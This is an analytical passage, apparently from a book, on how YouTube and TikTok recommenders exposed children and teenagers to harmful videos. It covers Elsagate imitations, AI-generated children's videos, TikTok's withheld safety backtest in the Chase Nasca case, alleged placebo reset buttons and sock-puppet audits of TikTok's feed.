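The pool video became similar to other home videos because the same strangers watched them. Producers can also create similarity on purpose, by copying a popular video closely enough to attract its audience. The best-known case is Elsagate, which internet users named in 2017 after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. The videos put familiar cartoon characters into violent or sexual scenes. Small children came across them on YouTube and on YouTube Kids, an app the company had launched in 2015 as a safer place for children. GBH (2017) reports that a mother found her three-year-old son watching a video in which, according to its title, the puppies of *PAW Patrol* pretended to die by suicide.

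### How producers copied trusted cartoons

Creators had a financial incentive to hold an audience for a long time, because doing so earned them both recommendations and a share of the advertising income. Small children would watch for long periods. *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, an essay by the artist and writer Bridle (2017), described compilations of nursery rhymes and cartoons that ran for over an hour and advertised their length. One nursery-rhyme channel had 13 billion views from 515 videos. Bridle warned that bots inflated such counts, so they don't measure how much children watched.

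The copying is documented too, because anyone could search for the copies. Bridle's search for "Peppa Pig", a British cartoon, returned about 10.4 million results, and YouTube had at least 17 million versions of a song called "Finger Family". Some uploaders pirated whole episodes, and others made new ones with the same characters. They also packed several trends into one title, such as Disney, "Learn Colors", "Finger Family" and "Nursery Rhymes". Bridle thinks they wanted to appear in search results, the sidebar and the autoplay queue. This is an inference, but it's hard to think of another reason for such titles.

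We can only infer from YouTube's published design how the copies came to be recommended beside the originals. The 2016 candidate stage ignored a video's images, so drawing Peppa Pig gave an uploader no direct advantage. The copied character and title helped by attracting people who also watched the originals. Suppose 10,000 people have watched a real episode, and an imitation gets its first 100 viewers from people searching for "peppa pig dentist". If 80 of them have also seen the episode, the similarity is 80 / √(10,000 × 100) = 0.08. An unrelated video with 100 viewers, one of whom has seen the episode, scores 0.001. The imitation therefore becomes a candidate for the episode's other viewers, including children who never searched for anything.

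Autoplay then starts the next video without anyone choosing it. A three-year-old can't read the title, and a parent in the next room may hear only a familiar tune. Nobody outside YouTube knows how many children reached these videos through autoplay rather than by tapping a picture or searching. Bridle found one counterfeit Peppa Pig video on the first page of search results for "peppa pig dentist". In the official episode, a dentist reassures Peppa. In the copy, she is more or less tortured, then turns into a series of robots and dances.

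Copying explains why the videos looked like Peppa Pig, but why they were cruel is the least documented part of the story. Some were plainly parodies for adults, some may have come from software that recombined popular elements, and Bridle could not tell which kind the dentist video was. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, by Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), found that among the videos they collected through searches related to Elsagate, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. This counts against the idea that cruelty held children's attention longest and that the recommender rewarded it. A cheaply made imitation could earn money without being disturbing, but a maker following the formula had no reason to take the frightening parts out.

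In another kind of children's video, engagement does tend to rise with signs of harm. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, used AI to look for signs of exploitation in 5,051 videos from 79 channels that star real children. Videos that showed children in intensive, performative work tended to get more engagement. This correlation doesn't show that producers noticed the pattern and responded to it.

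### What a toddler's viewing shows

Long viewing is particularly weak evidence of approval when the viewer is a toddler. Toddlers may not know how to stop a video, and may stare at something because it is frightening or confusing. They also can't answer a survey or use the "Not interested" button. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies child behaviour, describes meaningless videos for this age group as "just attention capture".

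Whether a selection is exploitative depends on what the viewer would endorse, but a two-year-old has no considered view. The closest substitute is what parents would choose if they knew what was in the video, but the makers of disturbing videos usually gave the videos innocent thumbnails, the still pictures that advertise them. Likes were not a reliable guide to which videos were suitable either. Papadamou and colleagues found that disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than suitable ones, and took this as a sign that somebody was manipulating the ratings.

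### The chance of reaching an unsuitable video

Papadamou and colleagues studied how easily a child could get from a harmless search to an unsuitable video on YouTube in 2018 and 2019. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students reviewed and labelled each of about 5,000 videos. "Suitable" videos were appropriate for children aged one to five and likely to interest them. "Disturbing" videos were aimed at that age group but contained, for example, sexual hints, violence or frightening scenes. "Restricted" videos were unfit for anyone under 17 and not aimed at toddlers, and "irrelevant" ones were harmless but meant for older people.

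Each video got the label that most of its three reviewers chose, and the researchers dropped the 4 per cent of videos on which all three disagreed. Of the remaining 4,797 videos, 929 were labelled disturbing. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate. The disturbing category was also broad, covering anything for toddlers that would need more than the mildest American film rating. A scene with an injection could count, so the results include milder videos than the one with the dentist.

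The team then trained a neural network to predict the labels from a video's title, tags, thumbnail, and statistics such as views and length, but not from the footage itself. With four labels it was right 64 per cent of the time, and the thumbnail alone gave almost the same result. Titles and tags added little because appropriate and inappropriate videos used the same ones, as we would expect if producers were imitating trusted cartoons. When the researchers merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for a program that called every video appropriate.

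To imitate a toddler, their software searched for a keyword, picked one of the top ten results at random, and then followed random recommendations for ten steps. It took 100 of these random walks for each keyword. Of the walks that began with ordinary children's searches, such as "tom and jerry episode", 1.3 per cent reached at least one inappropriate video. The study's headline figure, 3.5 per cent, came from walks that began with Elsagate search phrases with the offensive words removed. Both rates are too low to support the abstract's statement that children are "likely" to meet such videos when they browse, at least in a single session. But at the lower rate, a child who took one walk every day would meet an inappropriate video about once every eleven weeks.

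The real risk was probably higher than the published percentages, because the classifier missed many disturbing videos. The researchers inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate during the walks, and found that 1.6 per cent were disturbing. If that share held for all of them, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and caught fewer than 300. This estimate is rough, because it is based on only about five disturbing videos in the sample.

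The study gives little support to the idea of a rabbit hole. In the network around the Elsagate searches, inappropriate videos made up 3.3 per cent of the recommendations beside other inappropriate videos, compared with 0.6 per cent of those beside appropriate ones. Inappropriate videos therefore clustered together, but about 97 per cent of the recommendations beside them were for appropriate videos. Most of the inappropriate videos in the random walks also appeared at the first step. A real child might see different results, because children don't choose videos at random and their watch history affects what YouTube recommends.

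### What YouTube did, and with what effect

YouTube announced its main response in November 2017. In *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, Wright wrote that the company had terminated more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos that might endanger children. It restricted videos to adults if they combined family characters with mature themes. It had also removed advertisements from 3 million videos that showed such characters behaving violently or offensively, and then from another 500,000. Only the advertising rule targeted the motive for making the videos, because a counterfeit earned its maker much less without advertisements.

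Some disturbing videos still got through. Sophos, a security company, reported that the BBC's *Newsround* later found a video on YouTube Kids of *PAW Patrol* characters screaming on a burning plane, and that YouTube apologised again. By May 2019, 20.5 per cent of the disturbing videos in Papadamou and colleagues' collection had gone offline, but so had 9.65 per cent of the suitable ones, which suggests that YouTube's enforcement removed only about half of the disturbing videos that disappeared. The disturbing videos were on average 942 days old. These figures are not a fair test of the 2017 purge, because the researchers gathered their videos around late 2018 and could not include any that YouTube had already deleted. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a follow-up study, gives examples that were still online in May 2022, including horror parodies of Peppa Pig.

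In a separate case, YouTube agreed in September 2019 to pay $170 million to settle US charges that it had collected children's personal information without parental consent. From January 2020 it limited the data it collected on videos marked "Made for Kids" and stopped showing personalised advertisements on them. YouTube's *Safer Internet Day* (2020) reported that the company had also recently reduced the number of channels on YouTube Kids.

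The data rule protected privacy, but it applied equally to careful programmes and counterfeits, and it may have hurt the careful ones more. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-made cartoon costs $1,000 and earns $1,500, while a crude copy costs $10 and earns $30. If income per view falls by half, the cartoon loses $250 and the copy still makes $5. Low costs are an even greater advantage now that AI can produce a children's video for almost nothing.

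### AI-generated videos for children

Critics call cheap, mass-produced AI content "AI slop". Mother Jones' *This is your kid's brain on AI slop* (2026) describes a YouTube channel, Jo Jo Funland, that uploaded more than 10,000 videos in seven months, about 50 a day, while *Sesame Street* has published about 3,900 in its 20 years on YouTube. One Jo Jo Funland music video, supposedly about riding in a car, shows children travelling without seat belts and walking in the road in front of moving cars.

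Producers' methods are better documented than they were in 2017. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes the strategy as making videos in bulk in the hope that a few will go viral. 张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that some accounts keep trying different thumbnails and characters and use view counts to find the combinations that the recommender favours. Some channels also publish tutorials on how to do this. By contrast, Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos for children full time, told the New York Times that she was following a long-established model of children's television.

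Imitation may also work more directly than it did in 2017. YouTube's newer candidate system bases each video's code partly on its images and sound, so a video that looks and sounds like a trusted cartoon could get a similar code before the two share any viewers. This possibility follows from the system's design, but YouTube has not published evidence of it happening with children's videos.

The best evidence on how often YouTube recommends these videos comes from a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Reporters watched popular children's channels, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts in 15-minute sessions, reviewing more than 1,000 videos. They checked the videos by eye and with detection software. In one session, which began with a song from the channel CoComelon, more than 40 per cent of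 the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images.

Campaigners have generalised that figure from a single session. DIGIT reports that a letter organised by the children's advocacy group Fairplay cited 40 per cent as the share of recommendations following popular preschool shows in general. The letter's other figure, 21 per cent, came from the video-editing company Kapwing and refers to Shorts recommended to new users of any age. Nobody has published a reliable estimate for children's viewing as a whole.

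Futurism's *"Educational" YouTube AI Slop Encourages Kids to Play in Traffic* suggests that the share of AI videos is high because the recommender favours them, their makers manipulate it, or the videos are very common. It says all three probably contribute. Separating these explanations requires knowing what share of the available children's Shorts is AI-generated. If it is 40 per cent, a recommender choosing at random would produce the same feed, but if it is 10 per cent, the system is showing AI videos at four times their share. YouTube could calculate this figure but has not published it.

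Headlines also overstate how certain the harm is. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Mother Jones that such videos risk wiring a child's brain incorrectly. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, thinks short videos move too fast for children under five. Few studies have yet examined how short videos affect young children, but the case against showing toddlers a video of children walking in traffic doesn't depend on that research.

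YouTube updated its rules against mass-produced and repetitive videos in July 2025, and its chief executive, Neal Mohan, named AI slop as a priority for 2026. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. Kapwing had identified 278 popular slop channels with 63 billion views, some of them clearly aimed at children. Constantin also reports that people who make their own videos but never show their faces have complained that the crackdown penalises them too.

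YouTube has often acted on examples of children's videos that journalists sent it. It stopped five channels named by the New York Times from earning advertising income and blocked them from YouTube Kids. Sullivan (2026), in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, says it terminated seven more after the report in Mother Jones. In Fairplay's letter, more than 200 organisations and experts asked for general rules instead. According to The Republic, they want YouTube to label all AI-generated content, ban it from YouTube Kids, stop recommending it to anyone under 18, and let parents turn it off.

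YouTube replied that it already limits and labels AI content, Android Authority reports. But it requires labels only on realistic videos, so the rule exempts cartoons, which small children are most likely to watch. YouTube is also testing surveys that ask viewers to flag AI slop, but a parent who wasn't watching the video couldn't answer one for a toddler.

Automatic detection has improved since 2019. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) presents a test set of real AI-generated videos with 26 kinds of risk, and a method that examines each video over several rounds before judging it. Such a tool could detect a missing seat belt, which a classifier limited to titles and thumbnails would probably miss. YouTube would still have to decide what to do with the videos the tool found. In December 2026 Engadget's *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* reported that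 YouTube had not yet removed any video merely for being AI-generated, and that it offered users Google's own software for generating Shorts.

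## A teenager's TikTok feed and a withheld safeguard

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York state, died by suicide in February 2022. A year later, staff at TikTok, a short-video app, reviewed what its recommender had shown him. Nasca typed searches, which the toddlers who came across counterfeit cartoons on YouTube were mostly too young to do, so his account held some evidence of what he wanted as well as what he watched. The staff also recorded that TikTok had left his account without a safeguard against repetitive distressing videos, as part of an experiment on about 15 million people.

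### What the review found

Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the review in August 2026. The 14-page document is still sealed by a court, so the public knows it only through journalists and court papers. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok compiled it in March 2023, after the magazine asked about teenagers' safety. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, the magazine asked why TikTok was still recommending suicide content to Nasca's account a year after his death.

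TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos that the account received in his last two weeks. Of these, 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules. Almost 10 per cent did break the rules, mainly those on suicide and self-harm. The account received about 540 videos a day, including roughly 390 permitted videos on these themes and about 50 prohibited ones. Perfect enforcement of the rules would have removed only about one in eight of the videos in these two groups. As with the home videos of children on YouTube, most were acceptable individually, and the danger came from how the recommender combined them.

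Most of Nasca's searches were about sport and comedy. He also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by popular musicians who had struggled with depression. *Razkrili dokumente* reports that TikTok considered the song searches the probable trigger for the feed. Takvim's *TikTok’un gizli deneyi ortaya çıktı! 15 milyon kullanıcı etkilendi*, a Turkish account of the same document, describes them only as a possible influence.

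Other evidence from inside TikTok makes this explanation plausible. In a recorded company meeting, Ashlen Sepulveda, who worked on trust and safety, said that searches about fitness or diet can lead to videos about losing weight, and that soon the whole "For You" feed, TikTok's stream of recommended videos, is about disordered eating. CBS News' *TikTok employees raised concerns that app could be addictive* (2025) published her remarks after a court unsealed them. tportal's *TikTok je navodno vrlo svjestan negativnog utjecaja na tinejdžere*, a Croatian report on documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, describes employees who followed certain sad accounts for internal research and soon found their own feeds full of sad videos. They called this a "filter bubble", and it formed after about 30 minutes of continuous use.

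None of this proves that Nasca's searches for the songs led to the videos in his feed. Only TikTok could test this more firmly, by rerunning the recommender on his history without those searches and comparing the results.

### How a small interest can fill a feed

If a recommender learns from watch time, a feed can narrow quickly without further searches. Suppose a viewer watches each sad video for 30 seconds and each of the others for 10. Suppose also that the recommender chooses videos in batches of 100, and that the share of sad videos in each new batch equals their share of watch time in the last one.

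| Batch | Sad videos | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 25 | 25 minutes |
| 3 | 50 | 33 minutes |
| 4 | 75 | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 90 | 47 minutes |

In the first batch, sad videos take up 300 of 1,200 seconds, so they get a quarter of the next one. TikTok's real formula is more complicated, but any system that responds to longer viewing with more of the same will tend to drift in this direction. This is a rabbit hole in the sense that the feed narrows; none of the videos in the example needs to be more extreme than the last. By the fifth batch the viewer watches for more than twice as long, which is a success if the goal is watch time. A safeguard that held sad videos at 10 per cent would keep viewing at 20 minutes, so it would look worse by that measure.

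The calculation is the same whatever the reason for the extra 20 seconds. The viewer may enjoy sad songs or find comfort in hearing from people with similar problems. But a viewer in distress may lack the energy to look for anything else, or may keep going over the same painful subject. In that case distress causes the long viewing, and the recommender responds with more distressing videos.

This also makes statistics on heavy use hard to interpret. The Kentucky documents describe TikTok research that linked compulsive use to anxiety, among other problems. Long sessions may make people anxious, anxious people may watch for longer, or both. According to Takvim, Nasca spent more than five hours on the app the day before he died, which is consistent with either explanation.

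Under the working definition of exploitative selection, it matters whether Nasca would have endorsed this feed. Searching for a sad song is weak evidence that someone wants nearly 400 videos a day about sadness and mental illness, and watching the videos is not much stronger evidence.

### The safeguard and its control group

In December 2021, before Nasca died, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful in quantity, such as videos about loneliness or extreme dieting. In early 2022 it gave the new safeguard to about 90 per cent of US users and kept the rest on the old version. Engineers call this kind of A/B test a backtest, because it holds back a change from a few users after most have received it. On 25 January, TikTok randomly assigned Nasca's account to the group without the safeguard.

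Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the review's conclusion that the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". The document described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". DAU (daily active users) is the number of people who open the app on a given day.

TikTok replied that this was a routine test of whether the safety changes worked as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. A single experiment can measure both safety and use, so the reply may be true. But the document shows that TikTok accepted some loss of safety in order to measure use. The Pixel Envy blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had reduced use, which is not clear from the published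 quotations. The post also notes that Google first tries new features on a small group, whereas TikTok gave this one to 90 per cent of users, and suggests that TikTok may already have expected it to be an improvement.

There is a serious case for having some control group, because a safeguard can fail, or even backfire if people respond by searching for the videos it removes, and without one the company might never notice. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team accepted that A/B tests are common but told Bloomberg that this one was flawed because the control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

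The criticism of the size is easy to check for daily use. With n₁ users in the control group and n₂ in the other, and a share p of users opening the app on a given day, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Suppose p is 60 per cent and there are 150 million users. A control group of 15 million gives a margin of 0.03 percentage points, and one of 150,000 gives 0.25. TikTok could therefore have detected a change of half a percentage point in daily use with a hundredth of the group. Measuring rare outcomes takes more people. If one user in 1,000 gets stuck in a distressing feed, a group of 150,000 would contain only 150 such users. A group of 1.5 million would contain 1,500, enough for a useful comparison.

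Excluding minors from the test would have been difficult, because TikTok could exclude only those it could identify. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) reports, citing court records, that TikTok avoided surveying its users' ages because it feared having to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. TikTok called the report's citations cherry-picked. Excluding suicide content would have avoided this problem, since TikTok could have switched on the safeguard against such videos for everyone and tested it only on milder themes.

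The review recommended cutting the control group to less than 1 per cent of users and keeping people in it for seven days, instead of six months or a year. An update to the document warned that even a group one tenth the size would leave at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. Nasca entered the group on 25 January and died on 18 February. Under a seven-day limit, he would have had the safeguard from 1 February, before the two weeks that TikTok examined.

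### What the review and the test can show

The review is an unusually informative explanation of a feed, because TikTok could see every video and search and knew which version of the software had served the account. If journalists have reported the document correctly, it shows what the feed's main themes were and that the safeguard was inactive, and it identifies a plausible trigger.

The review doesn't show what Nasca would have seen with the safeguard on. Pixel Envy suggests that users of the newer version probably still saw depressing videos, which is likely, because the announced aim was to break up clusters of these videos, not to remove them. The review also can't establish that the videos caused his death, as Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has described him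 as a happy boy with no mental health issues until the videos affected him. The review can't confirm this from his use of TikTok, since a search for a lonely song might reflect earlier distress or just a taste in music.

The randomised test could estimate the safeguard's average effect. Y₁ is the share of a user's videos that would be distressing with the safeguard, and Y₀ is the share without it. The safeguard's effect on that user is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both numbers for the same person at the same time. Random selection makes the groups with and without the safeguard alike on average, so the difference between their average shares estimates the average effect.

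That average can be small even if the safeguard greatly affects a few people. Suppose it cuts the share of distressing videos from 80 to 30 per cent for one user in 1,000 and changes nothing for anyone else. The average across all users then falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which could make the safeguard seem hardly worth having. It would be more useful to compare only people who were already watching many such videos before TikTok assigned them to a group. Results for users with histories like Nasca's would be the best available guide to what the safeguard might have done for him, but they could only give a probability. TikTok would also have to measure mood to learn whether the safeguard affected it.

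TikTok has not published the results. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked the company 13 questions. They requested the complete results, including the differences between the groups, every measure TikTok used to evaluate the test, and how many minors it included. They also asked whether TikTok still withholds safety features from minors to measure the effect on its business. The letter accuses TikTok of putting a "price tag on safety". This goes further than the quoted passages, which show that TikTok measured use but not how it would have acted on the answer. TikTok's lawyer replied that the company could not hand over the document or answer in detail while court cases were under way.

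TikTok could have disclosed the test earlier, when Congress asked it in 2023 how many of its users had died by suicide. In May of that year, two months after the review, the company answered in writing that it did not believe the platform had caused any suicides. The review doesn't contradict that belief, but TikTok didn't mention the test in its answer.

Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under the Section 230 liability shield, and the parents have appealed. The senators want Congress to pass their Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. In *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, Reddick (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in the current session because lawmakers disagree about that duty.

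### When videos about suicide harm and when they protect

Repeated exposure to suicide content can be dangerous for vulnerable people, who may imitate what they see. Psychologists call this risk the Werther effect. *Razkrili dokumente* lists identification with the person shown, social learning and normalisation among the likely mechanisms. A teenager who keeps seeing hopelessness and self-harm may come to think they are more common and ordinary than they are. The American Psychological Association has called for reducing young people's exposure to content that depicts or encourages suicide and self-harm, and says technology should not steer them towards it.

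Stories about people who went through a severe crisis but found help, or other ways to cope, may instead reduce the risk for someone in a similar position. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of despair. *Razkrili dokumente* cites a systematic review of research on social media that found evidence of both effects.

This changes how to read the review's main figure of 73 per cent. According to Takvim, it included suicide awareness videos and accounts from people who had survived suicide attempts, along with videos about breakups and longing for a relationship. Some of these may have been protective, so they should not all be counted as harmful, but following the rules does not make a video safe. TikTok's categories recorded a video's theme and whether it was permitted, but the research suggests that its effect depends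 on whether it shows a way to cope.

It's also hard to infer from either effect what happens to someone who gets hundreds of these videos a day. One recovery story might help, but the same story among 50 hopeless ones may not. Even a feed of only recovery stories would keep bringing a person back to the subject.

A recommender that relies on similarity is poor at making these distinctions. Recovery stories and expressions of despair use many of the same words and may attract the same viewers, so co-viewing places them close together. If despair holds those viewers for a few seconds longer, ranking by watch time will place it higher. A safeguard that breaks up every cluster of sad videos also reduces the supply of recovery stories. To do better, TikTok would have to label videos by whether they show help and coping, then ask willing users how they feel to check the effect.

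### New York's allegations about the reset button

In October 2026 a judge unsealed further claims about TikTok's experiments. They come from an amended complaint by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who sued the company in 2024, alleging that it designed an addictive platform and misled families about its safety. No court has ruled on whether the claims are true.

The new allegations concern Algo Refresh, a tool that TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let users reset their recommendations. Biometric Update reports that in three experiments that year, TikTok allegedly gave some users a version that appeared to work but left the recommender unchanged. According to the complaint, TikTok placed users in these groups more than 19,000 times before the launch, over 28,000 times in April and over 16,000 times in May. The total of more than 63,000 may include some people more than once.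 TikTok allegedly compared these users with people who had the working tool to see how a reset affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

A dummy button has a scientific purpose. People who press "reset" probably differ from those who don't, since many are unhappy with their feeds, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. If everyone in the test presses a similar button and only some get a real reset, the difference in their later viewing shows what the reset did. But TikTok could have made the same comparison honestly by telling a random half of those who pressed the button that the reset would start the next day.

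People given the dummy would believe they had dealt with the problem. If the unwanted videos kept coming, they might conclude that resetting didn't work and stop trying to escape them. According to the complaint, a product manager for digital wellbeing objected at the time, writing that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Another employee defended the method as common in product testing.

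We can only infer what Nasca would have endorsed. But someone who presses a reset button has told the system directly that they want a different feed. If the allegations are true, TikTok ignored that signal and measured how much viewing and revenue it kept by doing so. That would be much stronger evidence of selection against the viewer's wishes than any number of hours watched. Such a practice would also complicate outside tests of TikTok's controls, because an automated account might be assigned to a placebo group without its operator knowing.

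The complaint also alleges that the working version changed little. It reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok began using the person's earlier history again. At the rate in Nasca's review, 200 videos is less than half a day's viewing, and at eight seconds each they would last 27 minutes. A distressed user could then see the same feed again without doing anything. The state also claims that the old history continued to determine which advertisements people saw.

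TikTok denies the substance of these claims. It told Reuters that it regularly tests features to see how they work in the real world, and that New York mischaracterises Algo Refresh (*New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, The Straits Times). Carville and Mekelburg report in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that TikTok has confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience". The company denies that this makes the platform less safe for them. The results TikTok has so far kept private could be used to check that claim for the safeguard against distressing clusters.

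## Tests of TikTok with automated accounts

TikTok's staff could review Chase Nasca's feed from the company's own records. Outside researchers don't have that access, so they study how the feed responds to viewing by creating accounts and using a program to watch videos. They call these automated accounts sock puppets, and they call a systematic test of this kind an audit.

### How an audit works

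Researchers register new accounts, each with an age and a country, and program them to follow a rule, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. At the same time, they run control accounts that differ only in the factor they are testing. They then label the videos each account received, usually by hashtag or with an AI model, and compare the results.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an account search for cooking and watch 25 of the videos it found. The account then scrolled through 200 recommended videos and watched only the 89 about cooking. A control account that skipped every video got 17 cooking videos in 200, so searching and watching added about 36 percentage points (44.5 − 8.5). The control was needed to separate the effect of personalisation from the cooking videos TikTok would have shown to almost anyone.

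An automated account does only what it is programmed to do, so researchers can test one behaviour at a time. A teenager who lingers on sad videos may also search for them and follow the people who make them, which makes it hard to tell which action changed the feed.

Chance is a bigger problem than it may seem. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts that behaved identically and compared the hashtags on their videos. For two videos with hashtags A and B, they used the measure

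similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which divides the number of shared hashtags by the number of different hashtags on either video. If two videos share 2 hashtags out of 10, the similarity is 20 per cent. The average between the two feeds was only 10 per cent, so a difference between one test account and one control may mean very little. TikTok also looks for bots. It banned five of the team's accounts during the audit and another 15 afterwards, and it may treat suspicious accounts differently before it bans them.

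### How strongly watching affects the feed

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues used TikTok's website to repeat the main tests from an audit published in 2022 and see whether its findings still held. The audit had concluded that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video had about as much influence as liking it. Each account in the new tests went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, and watched some videos for longer than others, liked some, or followed some creators.

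This time watching had the strongest influence, and its effect grew with viewing time. Stopping before the end of a video of interest made little difference, and playing it twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times led to a clear rise in similar videos. The 2022 audit had found little further effect from watching beyond 75 per cent of a video's length. If the new result holds, viewers send TikTok the strongest signal when they let a 15-second clip loop for a minute, whether they enjoy it or just can't look away.

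Factors other than TikTok's software could explain the change. Mosnar and colleagues found that accounts in the earlier study had sometimes played a smaller share of each video of interest than of other videos, which would have weakened the signal being measured. The content had also changed. The earlier accounts had looked for videos about a sports event held in the year of that study, and by 2025 few such videos were left to recommend. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream. The replication took nine person-months, partly because published code was missing or incomplete, which helps explain why few audits are repeated.

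The ranking of signals has a serious problem, which the team discovered when it requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. TikTok may therefore never have taken the likes into account, in which case the audit couldn't fairly compare their influence with that of watch time. The accounts that liked videos did start to receive many more videos on their chosen subjects after about 1,000 videos. If TikTok ignored the likes, something else must have caused that rise, which would show how much a feed can change by itself.

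The results also depend on how personalisation is measured. Another common measure is the popularity of the videos, because a personalised feed should contain more niche videos with fewer views. By that measure, accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer showed almost no personalisation. The average popularity of their videos fell by 2 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for their controls. The audit provides good evidence that watching videos on particular subjects for longer changes the feed, but much weaker evidence that watching matters more than liking.

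### Narrower feeds and more extreme ones

A rabbit hole that narrows the feed is easier to produce than one that makes it more extreme, but even narrowing depends on the subject.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts through US connections in September 2025 and January 2026. They assigned each account an interest and usually a side, such as supporting or opposing vaccination. They used a language model to check whether each video matched the account's interest and any assigned side, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound. If it matched, the program played the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped other videos after a second or two. Because the program always combined these three actions, the audit can't show how much watching alone contributed to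 the effects.

For one group of 32 accounts, the researchers built up an interest in a single polarising topic, with eight accounts for each. They then let the accounts use the For You feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. During this time the accounts also watched and liked any cooking video that came up. These are the total numbers of videos on the assigned topic that each set of eight accounts received:

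| Topic | Videos |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of the accounts interested in climate change, vaccines and the flat Earth. The politics accounts followed the same viewing rule, but politics rose to between 60 and 80 per cent of their feeds within days and stayed there, with cooking at about 25 per cent.

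Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok holds back topics that attract misinformation. Popularity alone is a poor explanation, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. If TikTok does hold these topics back, it isn't very precise. Accounts that started with videos debunking the flat Earth received an average of only eight videos on the subject, while those that started with videos promoting it received far more, mostly from believers.

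The shift to a feed dominated by cooking videos also depended on the program's rule, which was to like every cooking video it was shown. Each like signalled to TikTok that there was something else to show. A person with no interest in cooking would not have sent that signal, and the audit doesn't show what their feed would have become.

Four more accounts were set up to show equal interest in both sides of US politics. Their feeds already heavily favoured left-leaning videos and moved slightly further left, whereas some audits around the 2024 election had found a lean to the right. The researchers think news events during their test may explain this. Four accounts over about ten days are too little evidence to conclude that TikTok has a lasting political lean.

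In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used AI models to analyse TikTok videos and look for both kinds of rabbit hole. When an account showed an interest in food or beauty care, TikTok recommended more and more similar videos. For war and mental health, the researchers found no evidence that the feed led to extreme content, which counts against the idea that an interest in dark topics always leads to more extreme videos. But a test for extreme videos could miss the danger of a feed like Nasca's, which was harmful mainly because it contained so many sad videos.

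An automated account that follows a different viewing rule can get a more worrying result for the same subject. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns to steer TikTok's recommendations. The researchers choose a topic and a mood, and the program tries actions such as liking, watching and skipping. After each action it receives a score for how close the next video is to the target, and over time it favours the actions that score best. When the target was negative mental health content, the program got twice as much of it as a control did.

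The two findings are compatible, because a feed can get sadder without getting more extreme. *AutoLike* also measures how far TikTok's recommendations shift for an account that is deliberately steering them. A distressed teenager has no such plan, but one who lingers on every sad video and swipes past the cheerful ones sends TikTok many of the same signals as the program does.

### Harmful videos in young people's feeds

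Other audits measure how much harmful material TikTok shows to young accounts that express no interest in it. In the largest of these, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) created accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, three for each combination of age and country, and collected 36,971 videos between December 2025 and April 2026. The accounts moved on from every video within about a second, so the audit provides little evidence of how TikTok responds to watch time.

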